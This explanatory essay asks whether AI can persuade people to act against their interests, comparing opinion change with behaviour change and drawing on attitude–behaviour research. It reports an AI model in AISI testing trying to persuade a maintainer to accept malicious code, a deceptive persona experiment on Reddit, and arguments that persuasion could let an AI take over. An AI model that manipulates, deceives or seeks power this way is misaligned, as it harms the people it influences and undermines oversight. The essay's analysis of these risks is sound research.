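# Can AI persuade people to act against their interests? Changing behaviour compared with changing opinions

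## What counts as acting against one's interests, and how influence is measured

AI persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do through AI-generated messages, today usually in conversation with a chatbot. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* that, until recently, research on AI persuasion dealt almost entirely with opinions. But people do not always act on their opinions. After talking to a chatbot that favours a risky investment fund over a steady one, a saver may say in a survey that the risky fund is the better choice, or she may move her savings into it. Only the transfer could cost her part of her retirement savings, and we cannot infer how often chatbots cause such transfers from how often they change survey answers.

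An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, and researchers usually measure it on a rating scale. An intention is what the person says they will do. Behaviour is what an observer can record them doing, such as signing, paying, voting or getting vaccinated. People often do not act as their stated attitudes would suggest, a finding known as the attitude–behaviour gap. A message can also get someone to act without changing their mind, because they already agreed with it, which political scientists call mobilisation.

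### Outcomes in order of cost

Studies of persuasion count very different outcomes as influence. These outcomes are easier to compare when ordered by how much each requires of the person.

| Step | Outcome | The saver's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated opinion | She rates the risky fund as the better one |
| 2 | Intention | She says she will move her savings |
| 3 | In-principle commitment | She agrees to see an adviser about moving them |
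| 4 | Cheap action | She signs up for the fund's newsletter with her email address |
| 5 | Costly action | She moves a large sum |
| 6 | Action that harms the person who takes it | She moves money she cannot afford to lose, on bad terms |

An in-principle commitment means agreeing to do something without yet giving anything up. A costly action takes money, time, effort, reputation or safety from the person who performs it. There is no sharp line between low-cost and costly actions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave British participants an investment task. Participants first divided an imaginary £1,000 between two funds (step 1), then could ask for a meeting with a financial adviser (step 3), and finally chose whether to stake a £1 bonus on their strategy. They believed they could lose the bonus, but the sum was small, so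 the choice falls somewhere between steps 4 and 5. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a petition signature only when the person had entered a name and email address on a separate website, and they still describe the behaviours they measured as relatively low-cost.

We can assign an action to one of the first five steps by looking at what the person does and gives up. Step 6 also requires a judgement about what is good for her, so it is not simply a more demanding version of step 5. Giving up smoking takes months of effort and does the smoker good, while reading a bank password out to a stranger takes a few seconds and may ruin the person who does it.

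### Three meanings of "interests"

The simplest standard is whether a choice leaves the person with less money, or less of something else countable, than an available alternative would have. This material payoff is easy to record, but it depends partly on luck, so a loss does not prove that the choice was a mistake. The fairer test is what the person could expect when she chose. Some choices that look reckless pass this test. In the investment task, the staked bonus could double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, staking £1 would return about £1.17 on average, and a participant whom the AI talked into it would have made a reasonable bet.

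A second standard is the person's considered preferences, meaning what she wants on reflection, knowing the relevant facts. These can differ from payoff. Someone who gives £50 to a charity is £50 poorer, but that may be exactly what she wanted to do with the money. Conversely, the risky fund may offer the higher expected return and still conflict with an investor's settled wish to keep her savings safe until she retires.

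Considered preferences are hard to observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences and to infer those preferences from people's choices. Taken strictly, this view means people can almost never act against their interests, since whatever the saver picks is by definition what she prefers. To test whether she has done so, a researcher needs evidence of her preferences apart from the choice itself, such as what she said before the conversation or what she says after learning that the chatbot had instructions to steer her. Neither is decisive, because good arguments also change preferences, and changing her mind for good reasons does not harm her.

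The third standard is welfare, or how well her life goes for her. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists hold that it is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists that it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists that it includes goods such as knowledge or friendship, which are more than pleasure or satisfied desire. The encyclopedia's entry uses a case from Derek Parfit to show that wanting something and benefiting from it can differ. A free and plentiful drug gives no pleasure, but anyone who starts taking it wakes each morning with a strong desire for it and suffers badly without it. An addict who takes it satisfies a strong desire every day, yet it is hard to see why anyone would have reason to start. The donor's case is harder than it first appears, because her gift may be morally good and good for those who receive it, but whether giving was good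 for her remains an open question.

A study in which an AI gets people to give money away is evidence about costly action. It is evidence of harm only if the donors would, on reflection, reject their decision to give, or if giving leaves them worse off in a way that they or we would recognise.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and payment

If a chatbot paid people £20 each to sign a petition, the signatures would show the effect of the money, not of persuasion. In *Persuasion*, a survey of research on consumers, voters, donors and investors, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) therefore limit the term "persuasion" to influence through messages. They exclude outright coercion and monetary incentives, which change the real payoffs of a choice.

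Payment and coercion both change what a person stands to gain or lose. Kiener's *Coercion* describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer as a proposal to make her better off if she accepts. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on the baseline used for comparison. In Robert Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises one day to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Some philosophers think that even a true offer can coerce when refusing it would leave someone in an unacceptable position, and the debate extends to paying people to join a clinical trial when they have no other way to meet basic needs.

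The main distinction within persuasion is between rational persuasion and manipulation. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as influence that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs. A chatbot deceives our saver if it tells her the risky fund has never had a losing year when it has had four. If it tells her that everyone her age has already switched and that she will be left behind, it may manipulate her without saying anything false. Real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example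 of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body.

Philosophers have found it difficult to say what all manipulation has in common. Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), sorts most accounts into three families:

- Manipulation bypasses reason, often because the target does not notice the influence. This suits framing effects, such as patients' greater willingness to have an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate. It does not suit nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss.
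- Manipulation is trickery, which gets the target to adopt a false belief, a misplaced fear or some other faulty state of mind. Iago's treatment of Othello fits well, but nagging need not involve any trick.
- Manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Nagging and emotional blackmail now fit, and Iago does not.

Noggle's "Mistake Account", published in 2025, tries to explain both trickery and pressure as forms of manipulation. It holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty state of mind or an akratic choice (one that goes against the person's own better judgement). On this view, a manipulator who succeeds through pressure gets people to act against their considered preferences more or less by definition. Whether pressure works through akrasia is still disputed. For comparing experiments, it is enough to define manipulation more loosely as persuasion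 that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, including by deception.

People can also follow an AI that isn't trying to persuade them. Deference means adopting the AI's recommendation without weighing the alternatives oneself. For example, a saver defers if she asks an AI which fund to buy and simply buys the one it names. If the recommendation was bad, she may be as badly off as if someone had skilfully manipulated her into buying the fund.

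### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from the way a person is influenced. Manipulation damages her autonomy or the integrity of her thinking, whatever she does afterwards. Outcome harm is the harm that results from the influence, such as lost money or an injury. Either can occur without the other. For example, an AI may use only accurate facts to convince someone to eat more healthily, and that person may then develop an eating disorder. The outcome can also depend on the user, since advice to track calories helps one person reach a healthy weight and endangers another who is already underweight.

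Manipulation can also leave its target better off. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her to stop her from returning, which serves both her welfare and her own considered decision. Many people would still think it better if the friend had found an honest way to help, which suggests that the harm it causes is not the only thing wrong with manipulation.

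A count of a chatbot's manipulative phrases cannot substitute for a count of its users' losses, or vice versa. The distinction also matters in law. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Research ethics also rules out inflicting real harm on participants, as Akbulut and colleagues note, so experimenters use small stakes as a proxy. Controlled evidence therefore becomes scarcer towards the bottom of the table, and at step 6 most evidence has to come from outside the laboratory.

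### How experiments measure influence

To know what a conversation changed, a researcher needs to know what the same people would have done without it. Because nobody can observe one person both ways, experimenters randomly assign some people to a treatment group that talks to the persuading AI and the rest to a control group that does not. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, wealth, prior opinion and everything else, so researchers can attribute a clear difference between them afterwards to the treatment.

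The meaning of a result depends heavily on what the control group does. Hackenburg and colleagues had their controls chat with an AI about a neutral subject, so their comparison measures the effect of persuasion against no persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs static cards that also favoured one side, so their comparison measures what the AI adds to slanted reading material. Finding no difference in that design could mean that the AI and the cards both worked.

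Researchers report effects in several units, which are easy to confuse. For yes-or-no outcomes, the simplest is the percentage point. A rise from 20% to 30% is 10 points. For ratings on a scale, many researchers divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations is 0.3 points on that scale. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' two studies, the AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petitions by 0.15 standardised units. Because the units differ, we can't tell from those two numbers alone which effect is larger.

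Odds ratios need the most careful reading. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio is the treatment group's odds divided by the control group's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. With a ratio of 2, the share of people who act nearly doubles if the action is rare, from 1% to about 2%, but rises only from 50% to 67% if half the control group acts. The same odds ratio can therefore represent a change of 1 percentage point or 17, so readers need the control group's rate to interpret it.

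A percentage-point effect also depends on how many people received the message and how many were left to convince. Economists often adjust for both with the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow give as

$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

In this formula, $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action, and $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares that received the message. $y_0$ is the share that would act without any message. Researchers seldom observe $y_0$, so they usually substitute $y_C$. The formula assumes that exposure is random and that the message converts a constant fraction $f$ of those not already convinced. The share of each group that acts is then $y_0 + e f (1 - y_0)$. Subtracting the control group's share from the treatment group's and rearranging gives $f$.

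Suppose a bank offers 1,000 customers a chat with an assistant that recommends the risky fund, and makes no offer to another 1,000. Half of the first group open the chat, so $e_T = 0.5$ and $e_C = 0$. In the control group 20% move money into the fund, against 24% in the treatment group. Then $f = (0.04 / 0.5) \times (1 / 0.8) = 0.10$. The 4-point difference is 40 extra customers. Of the 500 who opened the chat, about 400 would not otherwise have moved their money, so the assistant persuaded one in ten of the people it could have persuaded.

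That reading assumes that the customers who opened the chat resemble those who ignored it, and they may not. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2022) shows that when people differ and only some receive the message, the usual formula often overstates the true rate. If the chat could not have persuaded any of the 500 who ignored it, the assistant could have persuaded only 40 of the 800 customers in the group who were not already going to move their money, or 5%. If instead everyone who was going to move money anyway had opened the chat, only 300 of its users were left to persuade, and the assistant persuaded 13% of them. The formula gives 10% in both cases.

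This difficulty disappears when everyone in the treatment group has the conversation and nobody in the control group does, as in an experiment that makes the chat compulsory. The formula then reduces to $(y_T - y_C)/(1 - y_C)$, but it is still accurate only if the message puts nobody off. If some savers who would have bought the fund decide against it because the chatbot pushed too hard, they offset some of those it persuaded, and the true persuasion rate is higher than the formula gives.

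## Three views on what AI can get people to do

Researchers who agree about what an experiment found can still disagree about what AI could get people to do outside it. Some think AI could be dangerous because they expect it to talk many people into giving up money, access or votes. Others think most people are hard to reach and that talking seldom changes what they do, even if chatbots do well with paid volunteers. A third group thinks studying arguments misses the main risk, because people often act on what an AI tells them without being persuaded by an argument. Several of the writers below hold parts of more than one position.

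### AI can already move people to act

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a post that AI would become "capable of superhuman persuasion" long before its general intelligence surpassed that of humans (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). By June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI was already better than people at persuading by text, including when the consequences were real. He was summarising a second study by Hackenburg and other researchers, in which AI was also better than professional fundraisers at raising real money for charity (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*).

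The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is more guarded. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), by AISI's Human Influence team, draws on dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants and lists current uses of AI. State-linked actors use AI to build false identities and get jobs as IT workers in Western companies, and extremist groups use it to recruit on a larger scale. In AISI's own testing, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI adds that such examples do not show how effective this influence is.

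Persuasion could lead to catastrophe by giving an AI, or a person using one, what they cannot get alone. Large projects take money, entering a secure system often takes a password or a colleague's approval, and changing a law or a government takes votes. Any plan that people would stop if they understood it also depends on inaction by those who could stop it. The AI or its operator might get all of these by talking to people, and each success can make the next one easier, since money pays for more conversations and access reveals whom to approach. Eventually, the AI or its operator could have more power than anyone can take back.

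Linch (2026), who writes for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that superhuman persuasion is key to many of the earliest and most probable routes to AI takeover. Linch thinks it could also do great harm without a takeover, for example by spreading false beliefs just when people need to make good decisions about AI. Linch uses "superhuman" for an AI that is substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai, but not necessarily irresistible.

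Even that may be more than an AI needs. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a superintelligent AI could do whatever powerful historical figures could, by choosing several human proxies and helping them take over a nation, though its author expects that an AI would have quicker ways to gain power. The comparison leaves out everyone with similar gifts who tried and failed, so it shows that great persuaders sometimes win power, but not how often.

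Someone who receives a strange request can normally check it with a colleague or look it up. An AI that many people use has an advantage no human persuader has had, because it can also influence the sources its target would check. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that can reach its target's close allies, constituents and social media as well as the target. If a minister doubts what the AI told her and asks an aide who then consults the same AI, the aide's answer is not an independent check.

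Laboratory results may also understate what an unscrupulous operator could achieve. Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) cites a covert experiment in which Zurich researchers used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to post on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView under invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The model ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. OpenAI contractors who rated the same model's written arguments placed it near the 78th percentile. The first figure is based on changed minds and the second on ratings, so we cannot infer from the gap how much the lying helped.

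*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to get someone to act is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them true evidence that it is, so deception may not be necessary. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades. He persuaded senators to exchange seats so that they got committees they valued more, and they knew that his future favours depended on keeping him happy. Many senators traded with him even though they disliked and distrusted him. An AI that knew what many more people wanted could find many more trades. Binder therefore treats rational persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be.

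The danger is that each person can gain from accepting a deal but lose more from the deals everyone else accepts. Suppose a million people each accept a deal worth £100 to them, and each deal gives the AI a little more power, which costs every one of the million a tenth of a penny. Anyone who refuses gives up £100 to save herself a tenth of a penny. If everyone accepts, each person gains £100 and loses £1,000. By the test of material payoff, nobody made a mistake in accepting, yet all of them would have been better off if the AI had never made the offers. Competition between AIs might get people better terms, but Binder doubts that it would stay even, because an AI that finds better trades can use the proceeds to extend its lead.

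Part of this is not persuasion as DellaVigna and Gentzkow define it, because someone who arranges a new trade changes the real payoffs. Pointing out a good opportunity that already exists still counts under their definition.

### When a small success rate is enough

Suppose an AI can talk only one person in 1,000 into doing what its operator wants. Most experiments would be too small to detect such an effect. But if the AI contacts a million people and the 1,000 or so who comply each send £500, the operator collects about £500,000. Such a low success rate is no obstacle when each conversation costs very little.

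More generally, if each of $n$ people complies with probability $p$, the expected number who comply is $np$. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one complies is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$, contacting 1,000 people gives a 63% chance of at least one success, and contacting a million makes success practically certain.

All of this assumes that the operator can use anyone who complies. An operator who needs the one engineer with access to a particular system has $n = 1$, and $p is probably well below average, because such engineers have training, suspicious colleagues and rules to follow. Approaching her 1,000 times is less effective than approaching 1,000 people, because she will be on her guard after the first odd request. If the system requires approval from two people and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of giving way, the operator's chance falls to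 one in 100.

Getting people not to act can be even harder, because everyone who might raise the alarm has to stay quiet. If five people could raise it, and the AI has a 50% chance of persuading each one to stay quiet, it will persuade all five only about 3% of the time.

| What the operator needs | Who can supply it | Is one complier in 1,000 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Anyone with savings | Yes |
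| A way into some company | Staff with a password at any of thousands of companies | Usually |
| A way into one guarded system | A few particular people, perhaps two at once | No |
| Votes | Voters in one contest | Only if the contest is close |
| Inaction | Everyone in a position to intervene | No |

Votes are an intermediate case. A thousand people who switch sides change the margin by 2,000 votes if they all live in one constituency, but by only 20 votes in each constituency if they are spread evenly over 100.

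The people who refuse also matter, because they can report the approach. If one in 100 of the million does so, the authorities receive 10,000 reports, ten for every person who complies. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* includes a similar objection from a friend of its author, that societies notice unexplained events and push back, whereas a hacker can take over a computer in a moment. Exposure may not matter to a thief who has already moved the money, but it would ruin a plan that needed officials to suspect nothing.

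One in 1,000 is also a higher rate than it sounds when it refers to everyone the AI contacts. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted with a texting chatbot replied. At that rate, a million contacts would produce 17,000 conversations, and the chatbot would have to win over about 6% of those who replied to persuade 1,000 people.

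### Behaviour resists talk

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, accepts that chatbots change opinions in experiments, largely by supplying relevant facts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls this the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is even more difficult. He expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for good purposes, such as helping people quit smoking, as well as for bad ones.

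Cost estimates lend this some support. Simon cites work by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving of a quarter to a half is far smaller than the price of running a chatbot would suggest, because someone still has to get the voter to start the conversation.

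Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, says experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have volunteered, so they read long, information-filled messages and trust the AI by default. Tadepalli also suspects that people who agree to discuss a subject with a stranger don't hold strong beliefs about it. Campaigns and intelligence agencies have strong incentives to use the same technology on people who have not volunteered, but Tadepalli finds no sign of success in the 2026 midterms or in the foreign influence operations that OpenAI has exposed.

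This is an argument from absence, so its strength depends on whether we would have noticed an effect. If an AI had changed millions of votes, we should be able to see it in election results. Those results wouldn't show whether an AI had defrauded 1,000 people, and Tadepalli deliberately considers only political and social media persuasion. The argument is therefore evidence against large effects on public opinion, but it is little evidence of how often AI gets money or passwords from a few people.

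We have reasons to expect people to resist AI persuasion whatever the technology can do. Throughout history, anyone who readily made sacrifices at a stranger's request would have been easy to exploit, so we should expect people to be careful about such requests. Outside experiments, people also hear opposing arguments. A voter may hear from one party's chatbot and then from its opponent's, and if both are equally persuasive, her views may end up roughly where they started. Finally, holding an opinion puts little at risk, but a saver about to move £20,000 could lose it, so she has a reason to wait a day and ask her brother.

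These considerations apply most strongly when the persuader is a stranger in a short conversation. Friends and partners influence people more than strangers do, partly because they have spent far more time with them. A companion chatbot that someone has talked to every evening for a year may also have more influence than a stranger, and a fifteen-minute study can't test this.

### Linch's tiers of persuasive ability

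Linch takes an intermediate position on what AI can do now. Linch uses a broad definition of persuasion, which includes deception, building relationships and directing people's attention as well as argument, and ranks ability in four rough tiers:

1. The median human.
2. The median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating.
3. The best humans, such as top comedians at comedy or Henry Kissinger at diplomacy.
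4. Genuinely superhuman, meaning meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways.

In October 2026, Linch's best guess was that AI stood between the first and second tiers overall. By December, Linch estimated that mid-2026 models ranked between professionals and the best humans in the laboratory, but between the median human and the median professional in the real world. Linch suspects that most researchers who run experiments in this field would rate AI as already weakly superhuman.

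Linch bases the lower estimate for the world partly on who uses AI. Software engineers have adopted it very quickly, as expected in a trade where it matches professionals at many tasks. In occupations that depend on persuasion, Linch sees only the level of use that is normal for office work. Adoption could be slow for other reasons, such as customers wanting to deal with a person. But if customers won't talk to a salesperson's AI, it is a poor persuader for now, so this explanation would leave the estimate largely unchanged.

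Linch gives the comparison with professional fundraisers less weight than Clark does, because the sums at stake were fractions of a pound. But Linch worries more than Simon or Tadepalli does, mainly about future developments. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated, because of signs in late 2026 that AI was speeding up that research.

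### Deference, attachment and deception

Our saver might defer to an assistant about which fund to buy without changing her opinions, because she had none about funds before she asked. An experiment that measured influence by changes of opinion would not detect the assistant's influence on her. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* objected that people will be tempted to defer to AI on every question of strategy as it becomes more competent, and thought it misleading to call this persuasion.

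Deference to AI can change what people do without anyone trying to persuade them. Altman's emphasis had shifted towards this concern by October 2025, when he explained in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* why accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. If millions of people take advice from one assistant, and its training has left it with a slight bias towards risky funds, many of them will buy risky funds although nobody intended it.

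People may also be less guarded when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote every reply and always argued against the participant's position, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

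Tomaino's proposed explanation is that people enjoy changing another person's mind but regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it. They then don't come up with reasons for their own view, which would have made them more resistant. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it was open to persuasion, and disappeared when participants received a single message that they could not answer. These were opinions about exercise, which people can change with very little sacrifice. But the results suggest that an AI can gain influence without better arguments, because people resist it less.

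People also act out of attachment. Someone who does a favour for a friend often has no view on whether it is a good idea, and the same may be true of someone who has come to care about a chatbot. Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied AI that exploits emotional vulnerabilities as well as cognitive biases in decisions about purchases and personal conflicts (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025).

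Deception can change what people do without changing their values or general opinions. For example, an employer who hires one of the false IT workers AISI describes can oppose employing agents of a hostile state both before and after the interview. She offers the applicant the job because she has a false belief about who he is, and given that belief, the offer is sensible. Measuring her attitude to foreign agents would not have predicted her decision.

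Part of this dispute is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes lying and emotional pressure, and the definitions used here also include deception, so only deference falls clearly outside. But the emphasis affects how to prevent harm. Teaching people to spot weak arguments does little for the saver, who never hears an argument and needs an assistant that gives good advice, or for the employer, whose reasoning was sound but who needs a way to check identities.

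Deferring to advice can be reasonable. Most people who follow their doctor's advice without studying medicine are right to do so, and a saver who follows an accurate assistant may do better than one who chooses alone. A high rate of deference becomes dangerous when the advice is wrong or when a third party has decided what the advice should be.

### Where the views part

One disagreement is about whether changing people's opinions changes what they do. If it usually does, we can already learn much of what we want to know from the large body of research on opinions, and Clark's confidence looks reasonable. If it seldom does, a chatbot may persuade people without affecting their behaviour. People who worry about deference think the link matters less than either side supposes, since someone may act without having changed their opinion.

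The writers also disagree about how far incentives protect people from persuasion. Someone who stands to lose money has a reason to be careful, and this is much of the argument that behaviour is hard to change by talking to people. Binder sees incentives as the persuader's main tool, because an AI can look for actions that people already have reason to take. Fraud raises a different problem, because people can guard only against losses they see coming.

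People disagree about whether the small actions measured in present experiments predict larger ones. An AI that gets more people to sign a petition or give away 50p has changed behaviour, and those who expect AI influence to grow take this as an early sign of what it could do with larger sums. Linch doubts that small gifts are a good guide to real decisions about giving. People may agree to small requests because refusing isn't worth the trouble, and that reason disappears as the requests get larger.

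Whether people engage at all probably depends on who starts the conversation. Most of the voters in Tadepalli's example ignored a chatbot that texted them uninvited. A saver who opens an assistant to ask about her pension has already given it her attention, so low reply rates to campaign messages are poor evidence about what the assistant could get her to do.

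## Does changing an opinion change what a person does?

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Asians was widespread. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and other establishments, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere asked the same establishments by letter whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that answered, 118 (92%) said no.

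Discussions of the attitude–behaviour gap usually start with LaPiere's study, but it is weaker evidence than its figures make it seem. Almost half the establishments never answered his letter. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2018) report another objection, that whoever answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. They also point out that the letter asked what the establishment would do, so it measured an intention, not an attitude. In *Attitudes versus actions*, Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue that later readers misunderstood LaPiere, who was mainly criticising questionnaires as a poor measure of how people really tend to act.

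The psychologist Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that the owners may have been consistent. Turning people away in person is harder than turning them away by post, so a moderately prejudiced owner might refuse only by post. A 2012 study fits this explanation. When researchers emailed bed and breakfasts about a honeymoon, owners declined or ignored the request more often if it seemed to come from a man marrying a man. When the researchers telephoned a different set of bed and breakfasts, every owner accepted, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation.

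In both studies, people behaved better than their written answers suggested. The usual worry about persuasion research is the reverse, that people will agree with a message but not act on it. Campbell's explanation also covers that case, because agreeing is usually easier than acting.

### General attitudes and specific actions

By the late 1960s psychologists had published at least 45 studies comparing people's attitudes with their observed behaviour. In one of the earliest, Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. He found almost no relation between their attitudes and how much they cheated.

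Allan Wicker reviewed studies comparing people's attitudes with their behaviour in 1969 and found that correlations between the two were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. At 0.30, differences in attitude account for only 9% of the variation in behaviour (the square of 0.30). Wicker doubted that people had stable attitudes that guided their actions.

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied that researchers had been comparing mismatched measures of attitude and behaviour. Of two equally religious people, one may give money to the church while the other organises its picnic. In one of their studies, attitudes to religion predicted single religious acts poorly but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a combined measure of 100 such acts. To predict one act, a researcher should ask about attitudes to that act. In their 1977 review, *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein found strong relations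 only when the measures of attitude and behaviour matched in at least their target and action.

The best evidence for this comes from eight studies that Stephen Kraus pooled in 1995. They varied only how closely the measure of attitude matched the measure of behaviour. Attitudes to the act itself correlated with behaviour at 0.54, while general attitudes correlated at only 0.13. The saver's opinion of moving her pension into the risky fund this month should therefore predict what she will do much better than her opinion of risky funds.

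Some attitudes also guide behaviour better than others. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, pooled 128 experimental conditions in which people formed an attitude to something new. These attitudes predicted later behaviour better when people could recall them easily and when they stayed stable. Direct experience strengthened this link. In an experiment with puzzles, attitudes correlated with later choices at just over 0.5 among people who had tried the puzzles, and at about 0.2 among people who had only seen them described. One-sided information also strengthened the link, probably because people who hear only one side have less reason to reconsider.

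An opinion that someone gets from a chatbot is second-hand, so it should affect their actions less than one based on their own experience. But a chatbot instructed to persuade presents mostly one side, which should make the person more likely to act on the opinion until they hear the other side.

Attitudes also predict behaviour better when people have more at stake. In one study, students could sign a petition against a proposed compulsory exam and volunteer to help the campaign. Attitudes correlated with single actions at 0.24 to 0.42 among the students whom the exam would affect least, and at 0.60 to 0.74 among those whom it would affect most. Attitudes predict behaviour less well when the behaviour is difficult and social pressure is strong. Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005), in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, pooled 797 studies and estimated a correlation of 0.41 for behaviour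 of average difficulty under average social pressure. When both were one standard deviation higher, the correlation fell to 0.30.

These correlations don't show what happens when a message changes someone's attitude. They compare people who already differ, and some of those people may have adjusted their attitudes to fit what they do. In *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, a 1963 address, the psychologist Leon Festinger complained that very few studies had checked whether a change of attitude altered later behaviour. He noted that the little data available ran somewhat against what psychologists expected.

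### The theory of planned behaviour

Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which extends his earlier work with Fishbein, is the best-known account of how opinions lead to actions. It has five steps:

1. A person has beliefs about what the action would lead to, and these produce her attitude towards it.
2. She has beliefs about whether people she respects would approve of the action or do it themselves. These produce a subjective norm, or sense of social pressure.
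3. She has beliefs about what would make the action easy or hard, which produce her perceived behavioural control.
4. Attitude, norm and perceived control together produce an intention. Their relative importance depends on the action and on the people concerned.
5. She acts on the intention if she really does have control over the action.

Researchers usually model the first step as a sum. If $b_i$ is how likely the person thinks consequence $i$ is, and $e_i$ is how good or bad she thinks it would be, then her attitude $A$ is

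$$A = \sum_i b_i e_i$$

Suppose the saver thinks the risky fund has a 60% chance of beating her present one and a 30% chance of a heavy loss before she retires. She rates the first outcome at +3 and the second at −3, so her attitude to switching is $0.6 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$. If a chatbot convinces her that the chance of a heavy loss is only 10%, her attitude rises to 1.5. But her intention to switch may hardly change if her brother still thinks switching is foolish and she doesn't know how to transfer a pension.

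The theory applies even when the beliefs are false. If the chatbot lied about the risk, the saver's attitude and intention would still follow from the false belief. The theory also does not assume that people go through every step each time they act, since they can rely on an attitude or intention they formed earlier.

The theory predicts intentions fairly well. Across several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), attitude, norm and perceived control together correlate with intention at roughly 0.63 to 0.71. Intentions predict behaviour less well. In *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, Conner and Norman (2025) combine meta-analyses of studies that measured behaviour some time after attitudes and intentions. The average correlation with behaviour was 0.42 for intentions and 0.30 for attitudes.

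### What happens when experiments change intentions

Sheeran and Webb stress in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* (2016) that how well intentions predict behaviour does not tell us how much changing people's intentions would change their behaviour. Their earlier paper, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), examined this by reviewing 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group and later measured their behaviour. In all of them, the treatment significantly changed intentions. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

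Behaviour therefore moved a little over half as far as intentions (0.36 / 0.66 = 0.55), when we measure each against its normal spread. This does not mean that 55% of the people who changed their intentions acted on them. Suppose half the comparison group intends to exercise and half actually exercises, and each depends on an underlying tendency that follows a bell curve. The average treatment would then raise the share who intend to exercise from 50% to about 75%, and the share who actually exercise from 50% to about 64%.

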